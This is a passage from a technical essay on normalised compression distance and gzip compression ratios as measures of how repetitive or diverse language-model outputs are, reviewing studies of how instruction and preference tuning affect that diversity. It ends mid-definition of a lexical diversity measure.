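The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. It is close to zero if y is a copy of x, and close to K(y) if x does not help to produce y. The information distance between two strings is the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x), which is roughly the length of the shortest program that can turn either string into the other.

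This distance needs scaling. In *Clustering by Compression* (2005), Cilibrasi and Vitányi point out that two mitochondrial genomes of 18,000 bases that differ in 9,000 places are very different, whereas two nuclear genomes of three billion bases that differ in 9,000 places are nearly identical. The normalised information distance therefore divides by the larger of the two complexities:

NID(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

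To get something computable, they replace K with the compressed size C. The extra cost of y once x is known becomes C(xy) − C(x), where xy is the two texts joined. The result is

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

If two answers compress to 400 and 420 bytes separately and to 500 bytes when joined, their NCD is (500 − 400)/420, or 0.238. Once the compressor has processed the smaller answer, the larger one adds only 100 bytes instead of 420. If the joined file compresses to 780 bytes, the NCD is 380/420, or 0.905, because the compressor can reuse little of the smaller answer for the larger one.

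The formula can be written as 1 − S/max{C(x), C(y)}, where S is the number of bytes saved by compressing the two texts together rather than separately. S is 320 bytes in the first case and 40 in the second. Hurwitz and colleagues note that several rival distances have this form and differ only in what they divide S by, which helps explain why they give similar results in experiments.

NCD largely avoids a weakness of the compression ratio because it uses only the saving from compressing two texts together rather than separately. An answer that repeats itself compresses to a small size both alone and in the joined file, so its internal repetition does not make it look similar to the other text.

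### What the proofs cover

Cilibrasi and Vitányi call a compressor "normal" if it meets four conditions to within an error that grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotency | C(xx) = C(x) | A second copy costs nothing |
| Monotonicity | C(xy) ≥ C(x) | Adding text never shrinks the file |
| Symmetry | C(xy) = C(yx) | Order makes no difference |
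| Distributivity | C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz) | Two texts that each share most of z must also share something with each other |

Gzip comes close to the first condition on short texts. The bunny text from the previous section compresses to 63 bytes. Two copies together compress to 65 bytes, because gzip can write the whole second copy as one pointer. The NCD of the text with itself is therefore 2/63, or about 0.03.

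Cilibrasi and Vitányi prove that NCD is a metric for any normal compressor, apart from errors that shrink as texts get longer. It lies between 0 and 1, is 0 for identical texts, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from x to y is never more than the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to y. Two answers that are both close to a third therefore can't be far from each other. But being a metric does not determine what the distance is sensitive to, since a distance based purely on shared spelling can also be a metric.

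The more ambitious claim is that the ideal distance, NID, is universal, meaning that if any distance in a very broad class places two texts close together, NID does too, up to a small error. For two reasons, this mostly doesn't cover similarity of meaning, though it sounds as if it should.

The broad class excludes distances that place too many texts close to each other. *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* (Cilibrasi and Vitányi) requires that fewer than 2^(eD+1) texts lie within distance e of x, counting only texts no more complex than x. Here D is the greatest distance from x to any such text, in bits before scaling. When e is 0 the limit is 2, so only x itself qualifies, and a distance that gave 0 to every paraphrase would fall outside the class. Suppose that D is 1,000 bits and that x has 2⁵⁰⁰ rewordings, all no more complex than x. Fewer than 2⁴⁰¹ of them can lie within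 0.4 of x, which is a negligible share. Any distance that the theorem covers must therefore count free choices of wording as differences.

The other reason is that full universality holds only for indefinitely long strings, as *Clustering by Compression* acknowledges. For strings of n bits, it covers only distances that a program of about log₂ n bits can compute. A 100-word answer has about 4,800 bits, which limits the program to about 12 bits, too few to hold a dictionary of synonyms, let alone the means to interpret metaphor.

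### Why optimality does not carry over to gzip

Replacing K with a real compressor weakens the guarantee further. Cilibrasi and Vitányi prove that if C(xy) exceeds K(xy) by at most a bits, then

NCD(x,y) ≤ d(x,y) + (a + constant)/k,

where d is any distance in the class and k is the larger of C(x) and C(y). The guarantee is useful only if the compressor is nearly perfect on the joined text. If gzip's excess were proportionally as large as it is on Wikipedia, a would be at least 70% of C(xy). Since C(xy) is normally at least as large as k, the error term would be 0.7 or more, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. And because K is uncomputable, nobody can work out the exact error for a given pair.

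A better compressor doesn't necessarily bring NCD closer to its ideal value. NCD depends on differences and ratios of compressed sizes, so it can move further from that value even when all three sizes improve. Cilibrasi and Vitányi saw no noticeable sign of this in their experiments. Later evidence is mixed. When Hurwitz and colleagues raised the effort setting of zstandard, an ordinary compressor, classification accuracy rose in 82 of 110 configurations, though by only 0.016 on average. But when Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) used language models as compressors in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, better compression did not go with better accuracy.

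The gap between gzip and the ideal is clearest when two texts differ only in their alphabet. *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification* (Cebrián Ramos, 2007) gives the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic script. Without the shared layout, the two versions have an NCD of 1, as if they were unrelated. A short program could convert one into the other letter by letter, so the ideal distance would be close to 0. Gzip can only copy strings of bytes, and the two versions have hardly any in common.

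Translation also shows how much wording matters. Cilibrasi and Vitányi grouped works by Russian authors, first using the originals and then English translations of the same pieces. The translations fell partly into groups by translator, so the distances reflected the translator's wording as well as the original author.

The inventors of NCD did not expect it to compare the meanings of words. In *Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity*, Cilibrasi and Vitányi explain that compression analyses the strings themselves, whereas words such as "red" or "home" get their meaning from how people use them. They used counts of web pages instead. "Horse" and "rider" appeared together often enough to give a distance of 0.443, though the two words share almost no spelling. This method has trouble separating opposites such as "true" and "false", which also tend to appear on the same pages.

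### Failures with real compressors

The NCD of a file with itself should be 0, so Cebrián Ramos and colleagues tested compressors by comparing files with themselves. Cebrián Ramos's thesis gives the results for the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of 18 files that includes books, papers and program code.

| Compressor | NCD of a file with itself, within the size limit | Limit on the two files together | Beyond the limit |
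|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 0 to 0.1 | 64 KB | Jumps to about 0.9, then approaches 1 |
| bzip2, best setting | 0.2 to 0.3 | 900 KB | 0.25 to 0.9 |
| PPMZ | 0 to about 0.1 | None | Does not apply |

Two identical answers can therefore score 0.3 with bzip2, while with gzip only texts with real differences would score 0.3, so an NCD means little unless the compressor is named.

The 64 KB limit for gzip is too high for most purposes. When a file is joined to its own copy, each passage is one file length away from its match, so gzip can find the matches in files of up to 32 KB. But when two different texts are joined, a phrase at the start of one may match a phrase at the end of the other, almost the full joined length away. Hurwitz and colleagues therefore recommend that the joined text fit into gzip's 32 KB window, which allows about 2,700 words for each of two answers. Borbely (2015) questioned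 whether compressors meet the conditions for normality on large files, since most successful applications had used small ones.

Very short texts have the opposite problem. Joining two files saves 18 bytes of header and trailer, which is a large share of a very short text's compressed size. If two unrelated one-sentence answers each compress to 54 bytes, the joined file takes up about 90 bytes, and the NCD is 36/54, or 0.67. The 400-byte and 420-byte texts would score 0.96 if they had nothing in common. A model that gives short answers would therefore look less diverse only because its answers are short. Subtracting 18 bytes from every compressed size before computing NCD solves this.

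Gzip's sensitivity to order also means that C(xy) may differ from C(yx). *Clustering by Compression* mentions using the smaller value but uses only one order because the differences were small. Computing both takes little compute for short answers.

Cilibrasi and Vitányi report that their distances often fell near the top of the scale, between 0.85 and 1.2. Values above 1 are possible because real compressors are imperfect, although the same paper reports that they rarely exceed 1.1. A difference of 0.03 between two models can therefore be meaningful or an artefact of the compressor, and telling which requires a baseline of unrelated texts of similar length.

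### Noise counts as difference

Random text is nearly incompressible, so it shares almost nothing with any other text, and its NCD from other texts is high. Cebrián Ramos tested this by altering a growing share of the bytes in one of two texts. For Poe's "The Raven" and "The Fall of the House of Usher", the fitted curve rises by about 0.09 by the time 60% of the bytes have changed, then falls slightly. The two works were already far apart, so turning one into gibberish changes the score by less than 0.1.

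Cebrián Ramos also grouped 14 texts by six authors, including Shakespeare, Machiavelli and Agatha Christie, with different amounts of noise. Without noise, the distances marked on the tree ranged from 0.912 to 1.005. With noise in 75% of the bytes, they were all between 0.999 and 1.000, which leaves hardly any difference to group by. The thesis describes the groupings as fairly resistant to noise, which may be true of moderate amounts.

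A high average NCD is therefore desirable only if the text is still readable, unlike the doctor story that broke down into code fragments.

### What gzip classification shows about text

The best-known test of NCD on ordinary text is a 2023 classifier by Zhiying Jiang, Matthew Yang and colleagues. Their paper, *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, computed the gzip NCD between a text and every labelled example, then predicted the text's topic from the nearest examples. The preprint, *Less is More* (2022), fits the method into fifteen lines of Python. The published paper reported that the method outperformed BERT, a neural language model from Google, on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training data, even though the method involves no training.

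Part of the result came from a scoring error that Ken Schutte discovered (Sinai, 2023). The method used the two nearest examples, which often had different labels. In these ties, the code counted the prediction as correct if either label was right, although a real user would not know which one to choose.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the results, breaking ties at random. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 0.820 to 0.730. On news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, gzip's lead over BERT disappeared. A fourth dataset, in Filipino, seemed to have identical training and test texts, so the near-perfect score on it was uninformative.

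Opitz also tried a much simpler distance, the share of distinct words longer than three letters in the two texts that appear in only one of them. It ignores word order and word frequency. When only the nearest example was used, which avoids ties, this distance averaged 0.765 accuracy against 0.754 for gzip and was ahead on six of the seven datasets.

Topic classification therefore gives no reason to think that NCD detects meaning beyond shared words. Articles about football share words such as "goal" and "league", and counting those words is enough to identify the topic. Telling positive tweets from negative ones was harder. Guessing scores 0.5 on this task, and with 1,000 labelled examples per class, gzip scored 0.559 using the single nearest example. The word-overlap distance scored 0.597, and a trained classifier based on word counts scored 0.692. Tweets are short, which puts gzip at a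 disadvantage, but the result is also what one would expect from string matching. Two answers that take opposite sides on the same question may share most of their vocabulary.

NCD is sensitive to how words are arranged as well as to which words two texts share. Granados, Koroutchev and Rodríguez (2025) distorted texts step by step and grouped them with a compression-based method. In strongly structured datasets, the groupings got worse as the structure disappeared. This is to be expected, because gzip can copy a whole repeated phrase with one pointer but needs several if the same words are scattered. This sensitivity is useful for tuned models, where one wants to detect stock phrases and templates, but it doesn't help detect one idea expressed in ten different wordings.

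Results also depend heavily on the choice of method. Hurwitz and colleagues started from the gzip classifier with a single nearest example, then varied the compressor, the distance and the way of predicting a label. The best combination raised accuracy on a collection of news articles by 0.17. A conclusion about compression in general should not rest on gzip and NCD alone.

### From pairs to sets

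NCD compares two texts, but a response set may contain 16 or 50. The obvious way to score a set is to average the NCD over all pairs. A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 120 for 16 responses.

Cohen and Vitányi (2013), in *Normalized Compression Distance of Multisets with Applications*, define a single distance for a whole collection instead. A multiset is a set that may contain the same item more than once, as response sets often do. For a multiset X, the first step is to compute

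NCD₁(X) = (C(X) − min C(x)) / max C(X without x),

where C(X) is the compressed size of all the texts joined together, and the minimum and maximum run over the texts x in X. With two texts, this is the ordinary NCD. The multiset NCD is then the largest value of NCD₁ for X or for any smaller collection of at least two texts from X.

The definition takes the maximum because NCD₁ on its own is not a metric. Cohen and Vitányi consider two unrelated texts x and y of similar complexity. NCD₁ is 1 for the pair, but adding a second copy of y lowers it to about 0.5, which breaks the triangle inequality. With the maximum, adding a text can never lower the distance.

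This fixes the mathematical problem but makes the measure a poor indicator of collapse. The next table assumes an ideal compressor and ten responses that each compress to 400 bytes on their own. When the responses are compressed together, a copy of an earlier response adds no bytes, while an unrelated one adds the full 400.

| Ten responses | Average pairwise NCD | NCD₁ | Multiset NCD |
|---|---|---|---|
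| Ten copies of one text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine copies of one text, one unrelated text | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Five copies each of two unrelated texts | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ten unrelated texts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single unusual response is enough to raise the multiset NCD from 0 to 1. Cohen and Vitányi also call it the "diameter", and like a diameter it depends on the outliers. A model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten would score as well as one that never repeats itself. NCD₁ avoids that extreme but doesn't distinguish a nine-to-one split from an even one. The average does, so it is the best of the three for a response set.

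A further problem is that NCD₁ approaches 1 as the joined file grows and any single text becomes a small part of it. Cohen and Vitányi computed NCD₁ for ten collections of handwritten digits, one for each digit, and all the values lay between 0.968 and 0.995. To classify a new item, they use the change in NCD₁ when the item joins a collection, because taking the maximum removes useful differences.

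The exact multiset NCD also takes a lot of computation, because it requires NCD₁ for every subset, which means about 65,000 subsets for 16 responses and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Cohen and Vitányi give a shortcut that repeatedly removes the text whose removal reduces the compressed size least, and keeps the highest NCD₁ it finds. This takes on the order of n² compressions but may miss the true maximum. In addition, the whole response set has to fit into gzip's window, whereas the pairwise average needs only two responses to fit.

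The average pairwise NCD can't detect a response that combines material from several others. Suppose x and y are unrelated and z consists of half of each. The distance is 1 between x and y and 0.5 between z and each of them, so the average is about 0.67 even though z adds nothing new. An average also hides groups, since five copies each of two texts may score the same as ten texts that all overlap moderately. Reporting the spread of the pairwise distances, or grouping the responses by distance, reveals such patterns.

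### NCD is rare in studies of tuned models

Studies that apply a file compressor to the outputs of preference-tuned models nearly always report a compression ratio. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) is typical. For each prompt, it joins N responses, compresses them with gzip, and divides the compressed size by the original size, which gives the inverse of CR. It then averages the results over all prompts.

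The closest work to an NCD study is by Tieman and Markou, who use compression distances between the outputs of different models to predict whether those models fail on the same questions. They compare different models rather than one model before and after tuning, so their results do not show whether tuning makes a model's answers more alike.

CR's speed, the usual argument for it and the reason Nair and Wang chose it, matters much less for response sets, where only answers to the same prompt need comparing. With 50 answers to each of 500 prompts, there are 612,500 pairs. In a test on Opitz's laptop, gzip took 245 seconds for about three million pairs of short news texts, so the 612,500 pairs would take about a minute, or several minutes if the answers are long.

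Researchers could therefore add the average pairwise NCD to a study of tuned models with almost no extra work. They would draw the same number of answers per prompt from the base model and from the model after each training stage, then compare each average with that of unrelated texts of the same lengths.

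## Do tuned models produce more compressible text?

Tuned models often produce more compressible text, but not always. Studies that seem to disagree have often compressed different things. Some compress each document on its own, which measures how much a text repeats itself. Others join several answers to one prompt, or pool answers to hundreds of prompts. If tuning stops a model from repeating itself within an answer but makes it give much the same answer to a prompt every time, those answers will be less compressible individually but more compressible when joined.

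### One document at a time

Hadad and colleagues split human texts into an opening and a continuation, then compared the human continuations with those six models wrote for the same openings. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta had tuned the Instruct versions with SFT and DPO. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the openings and the requested continuations were each 500 words long.

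In a sample of 1,000 human and 1,000 model documents of about 480 words each, the model texts had the higher median compression ratio. They also varied more, with a tail of unusually compressible documents. These results were consistent with those for the full dataset. Documents made of random words from the corpus compressed much less than either group.

The gap between human and model texts widened only after about 20 sentences, so in a study of short answers, the same models might look no more repetitive than people.

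The GPT texts were the most compressible, although they used a comparatively wide range of words for their length. Hadad and colleagues conclude that the redundancy comes from regular structure rather than repeated words. Gzip doesn't analyze grammar, so regular structure only helps it compress a text if it produces repeated strings or an uneven mix of characters. Word endings are one possible source, though Hadad and colleagues did not test this explanation. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* reports that the instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the door open", two to five times as often as people did. "Leaving" and "smiling" count as two different words, but gzip can copy "ing " from one to the other.

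Each document can also be varied while the corpus has a narrow vocabulary, if every document draws on the same words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use more distinct words and phrases than models across a whole corpus. One model-written book in that study contains "despite these challenges" 16 times and "I began to" more than fifty times.

On these measures, the Instruct versions of Llama were closer to human text than the base versions, though still distinguishable from it. If tuning always made text more redundant, we would expect the opposite. However, *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* reports that the base versions were better at imitating human grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. A base model may write individual sentences that are more like a person's but still repeat itself more.

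Hadad and colleagues also computed the NCD between each text and a copy with the words shuffled within each sentence. Both versions contain the same words, so the distance indicates how much word order affects gzip's compression. It also depends on sentence length, because a three-word sentence has six possible orders and a long one has millions. It does not measure how similar two answers are.

A classifier that used these features, along with word statistics such as the share of distinct words, distinguished human from model text with 93% accuracy. But always answering "model" would already be right about 86% of the time if the six models and one human source each supplied equally many documents. On the harder task of identifying which of the seven sources wrote a text, accuracy was 65%, about the same as the 66% that an earlier classifier achieved on the corpus with dozens of linguistic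 features.

Hadad and colleagues then compared 9,279 Wikipedia pages with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia made by using the language model Grok to rewrite and expand Wikipedia articles. The Grokipedia pages again had a more even spread of words and were more compressible. The difference was clearest at around 50 sentences and had mostly disappeared by 500. Hadad and colleagues attribute part of this decline to Grok rewriting mainly the beginning of each page, which leaves later passages largely human-written.

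Their comparison of social media posts gave a different result. On Moltbook, where AI agents write all the posts, short posts were slightly less compressible than Reddit posts of the same length, and the difference shrank after about 25 sentences. Moltbook posts also contained a higher share of distinct words. The Reddit posts were from before 2018, to exclude AI-generated text, so the two sets probably differ in subject as well as authorship. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the posts were too short for regularities to build up, and that prompts for casual conversation made the agents write less uniformly.

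### Why one study found the opposite

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* found machine text less compressible than human text. The compression test used 200 samples from M4, a collection of human and machine texts. It did not include the paper's main subject, "humanised" text that Mistral-7B-Instruct had rewritten to sound more human. Most of the machine text in the study came from Bloomz, a 2022 model that was fine-tuned on many tasks but not preference-tuned, so the result provides little evidence about preference-tuned models.

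Length may explain part of the difference. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives about 3 as the usual compression ratio for gzip. The study's ratios were well below that, at 1.70 for machine text and 1.85 for human text, which suggests that its documents were short. The study did not match lengths, and the machine texts were probably shorter, since they averaged 50 verbs against 62 in the human texts.

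Length also affects the study's main evidence that rewriting makes text more varied. The share of distinct verbs rose from about 0.76 to 0.92 after rewriting, but Mistral had mostly shortened the texts, to an average of 18 verbs. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 17 distinct verbs per rewritten text, compared with 38 in the original machine texts and 35 in the human ones. The difference between the original machine texts and the human ones is more convincing, because the machine texts contained slightly more distinct verbs despite having fewer verbs in total.

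One model can also produce quite repetitive or quite varied text depending on the style the prompt requests. In another experiment in the same paper, Mistral wrote on 100 topics for a child, for a general reader and in the style of somebody with a PhD. The share of distinct verbs was 0.76 for the child versions, 0.82 for the general versions and 0.95 for the PhD versions. The child versions had the lowest share even though they were the shortest, at 112 tokens against 197 for the general versions and 184 for the PhD versions, which should have raised it.

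The mix of genres in the human texts could also affect the result greatly, since there are only 200 samples. M4 includes WikiHow guides, Reddit posts and scientific abstracts, and some of these genres are formulaic even when people write them. The result may still be right for Bloomz, but Hadad and colleagues controlled for length and gave people and models the same openings, so their comparison is the better guide to newer models.

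### Several answers to one prompt

*Diverse Preference Optimization* comes closer to testing whether a model keeps giving the same answer, because it compresses joined answers to the same prompt. The paper introduces a training method, DivPO, which changes how developers choose the pairs of answers for DPO. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
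2. Answers near the top of the score range form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. A setting, ρ, determines how wide these groups are. With scores from 0 to 1 and ρ at 10%, the top group starts at 0.9 and the bottom group ends at 0.1.
3. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the preferred one, and the least unusual answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO formula.

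In this paper, ordinary DPO pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how common its words are in the group, or by prompting another language model.

In one experiment, models listed five words for a story with a given title, 16 times per title. The CR values in the next table are approximate because they are converted from the paper's average ratios. The DivPO versions shown use probability to judge how unusual an answer is. The win rate is how often a reward model preferred a model's answers to those of the starting model.

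| Model | CR of 16 joined lists | Distinct words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (starting model) | 2.01 | 47.8 | – |
| After SFT | 3.16 | 22.8 | 83% |
| After DPO | 2.53 | 31.1 | 84% |
| After DivPO, ρ = 1% | 2.76 | 26.2 | 88% |
| After DivPO, ρ = 10% | 2.43 | 34.3 | 84% |
| After DivPO, ρ = 30% | 1.93 | 54.3 | 68% |
| After DivPO, ρ = 50% | 1.68 | 72.1 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 3.07 | 29.9 | 87% |

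DPO made the lists more redundant, but SFT on the highest-scoring answers increased redundancy more, so the increase is not specific to preference tuning. DivPO lowered redundancy below the starting level only at high values of ρ, where the answers also received lower reward-model scores. At ρ = 1%, DivPO's lists were more redundant than those of ordinary DPO.

The experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already preference-tuned, so its results measure the effect of further tuning, not the whole change from a base model.

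The pattern was similar for general instructions, with 32 answers per prompt. CR was 4.00 for the starting model and 5.28 after DPO, while the DivPO models ranged from 3.85 to 4.53. These values cannot be compared with those for the word lists because the number and length of the answers differ. Gzip's window holds all 32 answers only if they average less than about 170 words.

In a third experiment, the starting model wrote one-paragraph stories using the word lists. CR was 2.73 with the starting model's words, 2.84 with DPO's and 2.65 with DivPO's at ρ = 30%. Because the same model wrote all the stories, the differences reflect only the words it was given.

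The paper's other evidence that DPO reduces diversity is weaker than it looks. Models generated a character's name, city and occupation 10,000 times, and the share of distinct values among correctly formatted outputs fell from 24% to 20% after DPO. But the starting model formatted only 46% of its outputs correctly, compared with 99% after DPO, and the share of distinct values tends to fall as the pool grows. Multiplying the shares by the pool sizes gives about 1,100 distinct values per attribute before DPO and 2,000 after. DPO on fresh samples from the model during training did narrow the output, to about 850 distinct values per attribute from a pool more than twice as large as the starting model's.

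DivPO does well on CR partly because it rewards answers with rare words or low probability, which encourages the unusual wording that a compressor detects. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" in 11 of 16 lists, while the DivPO model used "perspicacious", "fathomless" and "maelstrom". This more varied wording doesn't necessarily mean more varied story ideas.

In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) tested DivPO on NoveltyBench, which depends less on wording. It groups functionally equivalent answers and counts the groups, so a higher number means more distinct answers.

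| Model family | Base | Instruct | Instruct + DPO | Instruct + DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 |

DivPO did not increase the number of distinct answers in any of the three model families. On Llama it avoided most of the loss that ordinary DPO caused, but this advantage is smaller than the compression results suggest. Samuel and colleagues used different prompts from the original paper and trained each model once, so they may not have found DivPO's best settings.

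The base models gave far more distinct answers than any tuned version, but some of that variety may come from failing to do the task. On a separate test of instructions that a program can check, the base models succeeded in 9% to 35% of cases, compared with 74% to 82% for the Instruct models.

### Sentence patterns

Work on sentence patterns has mostly used pools of answers to different prompts. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) tagged every word with its part of speech and looked for the most frequent sequences of four to eight tags, which they called templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template. Besides CR-POS, the researchers reported the template rate (the share of texts containing at least one template) and the number of templates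 per word.

They asked nine instruction-tuned models to summarise reviews of 500 films and compared the model summaries with human ones. The next table shows some of the results for templates of six tags.

| Source | Mean words | CR-POS | Template rate | Templates per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 25 | 5.31 | 46.4% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 204 | 6.11 | 98.2% | 4.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 194 | 6.45 | 97.0% | 4.1 |
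| Mistral-7B | 186 | 6.29 | 99.6% | 4.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 127 | 6.87 | 93.0% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 106 | 6.39 | 99.2% | 15.1 |
| Alpaca-13B | 93 | 6.28 | 89.2% | 5.3 |

The template rates make the models look about twice as formulaic as people, but the model summaries were four to eight times as long, so they had more chances to contain a template. Per word, GPT-4o, OLMo and Mistral barely differ from people, while Llama-3-70B still looks noticeably more formulaic. The CR-POS values have the same weakness because the researchers did not cut the texts to equal length.

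The comparison also depends on genre. In summaries of medical evidence, human authors used 4.9 templates per 100 words, a higher rate than seven of the nine models. People writing these summaries tend to follow set formulas such as "There is insufficient evidence to support".

The study offers little evidence that preference tuning in particular increases the use of templates. It included no base models, and Alpaca-7B, which was not preference-tuned, had the highest CR-POS on both the medical reviews and a set of news articles.

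To find out where templates come from, Shaib and colleagues examined OLMo, whose training data is public. They found 75% of its templates among the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a sample of the pretraining data, compared with 34% of other sequences. OLMo had begun to favour the templates by its first saved checkpoint, after four billion tokens of pretraining. The researchers conclude that models learn templates in pretraining and that later tuning does not overwrite them.

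That is convincing about where templates come from, but tuning could still make a model use them more often. Later evidence suggests it does for stock phrases. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found "testament to" 222 times per million words in model-written English, against 7 in a human reference corpus. The phrase came mainly from instruction-tuned models and was rare or absent in base models.

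Compression is a poor way to detect this habit, though a simple phrase count finds it easily. The phrase appears 222 times per million words, or about once every 4,500 words. A 500-word document will almost never contain it twice, so gzip has no earlier use to copy. Even in a pooled file, the previous use will sometimes lie outside gzip's window, which holds about 5,500 words.

Later studies have mostly moved from compression to direct measures of grammar. *Domain Regeneration* (2025) had models regenerate human-written text from particular domains and found that the new versions varied less in sentence complexity and had fewer extreme cases. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) used template counts to compare two collections of model-written stories. "Once upon a time" appeared in 59% of the stories in TinyStories, the older collection, while the most common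 four-word phrase in SimpleStories appeared in only 7%. Developers can apparently avoid much formulaic phrasing by changing how they generate the text.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared base models from 2023 with newer instruction-tuned models. The models wrote opening paragraphs for New York Times headlines, and a detailed computer grammar of English identified the constructions in each sentence. Journalists used the widest range of constructions, followed by the base models and then the newer models. The base models were more diverse than the journalists in their word types, which record how a word behaves grammatically, but the newer models had lost much of that diversity.

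Instruction tuning is a plausible cause, but the comparison cannot isolate it because the newer models also differ in training data, often in size, and in the prompts they received. The base models only had to continue a headline and three opening words, while the newer models were told to write as a professional journalist and produce a paragraph of two or three sentences.

### What determines the direction

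The effect of tuning may depend most on the starting model. Base models sometimes fall into loops, and looping text compresses extremely well. If tuning removes the loops, it lowers the average CR of single documents even if the remaining answers become more formulaic. Removing loops could explain why Hadad and colleagues found instruction-tuned Llama closer to human text. Loops may also explain their tail of very compressible documents, although they do not report which models produced it. The starting model in the DivPO experiments had already been preference-tuned and probably had few loops left, so further tuning mainly added redundancy.

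Loops can also hide a growing similarity between answers. In the hypothetical case in the next table, a base model and its tuned version each produce ten answers of 3,000 bytes. An ordinary answer compresses to 1,500 bytes and a looping one to 200. The figures leave out the small saving from joining unrelated texts.

| Assumed case | Sum of separate sizes | Saved by joining | Joined size | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
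| Base: two answers loop, no shared wording | 12,400 | 0 | 12,400 | 2.42 |
| Tuned: no loops, much shared wording | 15,000 | 2,000 | 13,000 | 2.31 |

The tuned model has the lower compression ratio, even though it is the only one whose answers resemble each other. If a study compresses each document separately, comparing medians instead of averages keeps a few documents that loop from distorting the result. This does not help when the documents are joined into one file, because the file has only one ratio.

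Sampling settings can have a similar effect. Gude and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The penalty discourages loops and may be one reason the base models looked so varied in their study. When OLMo wrote without a prompt, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered its CR-POS from 6.74 to 5.98, a difference as large as that between GPT-4o's film summaries and the human ones.

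OLMo's CR-POS was 702.8 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so gives the same output every time for the same input. The file presumably contained one text of about 48 words, repeated many times. The score is a result of the sampling method and would be similar for almost any model, tuned or not.

Even with matched sampling settings, a study needs to compress documents both separately and joined together to show whether a tuned model has stopped repeating itself within each answer while its answers have become more alike. Hadad and colleagues measured only documents compressed separately, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* reports only documents compressed together, so neither can show this.

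## Can meanings converge while wording stays varied?

Compressing a model's answers separately and together would show whether wording repeats within answers or across them, but not whether the answers mean the same thing, because a text's gzip score hardly changes even when the text becomes meaningless.

### Scrambled letters compress just as well

Suppose we replace every letter in a text with the next one in the alphabet, so that "Time is a river that carries us all" becomes "Ujnf jt b sjwfs uibu dbssjft vt bmm". The result is unreadable, but any string that appeared twice in the original still appears twice, the same distance apart, so gzip writes the same pointers. The bunny text from earlier still compresses to 63 bytes after this replacement, because gzip's standard codes use 8 bits for every English letter. In a longer file, gzip fits its codes to how often each character occurs.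 Each new letter occurs as often as the one it replaced, so only the description of the codes can change in size, and that is a small part of the file.

The compression ratio (CR) and the NCD depend only on these sizes, so scrambling every answer in the same way barely changes either score, even though it destroys the meaning. Paraphrasing changes the scores while keeping the meaning. Gzip scores therefore measure patterns of characters, and they reflect meaning only when meaning and wording change together.

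Wording and meaning often vary together. Answers on different topics use different words, and a model that repeats an answer word for word also repeats its meaning. Nair and Wang rely on this link when they use gzip to measure how varied the arguments for a value such as honesty are. But if a model made one argument for honesty in twenty different wordings, honesty would still get a high diversity score. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) traces each token to its source and uses compression only as a check, because compression detects predictable text whatever makes it predictable.

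### Following Olmo 3 through its training

The most detailed evidence on whether the link survives tuning comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released a copy after each training stage, in three lineages that share a base model:

- Think went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then DPO, then RLVR.
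- Instruct started from Think's SFT model and had a second round of SFT on examples from a wider range of sources, followed by its own DPO and RLVR.
- RL-Zero consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For most tasks, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They removed any written-out reasoning before scoring the answers with four measures.

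Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is a lexical measure. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. If the 16 answers contain T n-grams in total, of which U are different, and the model's vocabulary has V tokens, then

EADₙ = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)).

The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws from V equally likely ones. It grows more slowly than T, so the score penalizes long answers less than the plain share U/T does. The final score averages the results for n from 1 to 5 and cannot exceed 1.

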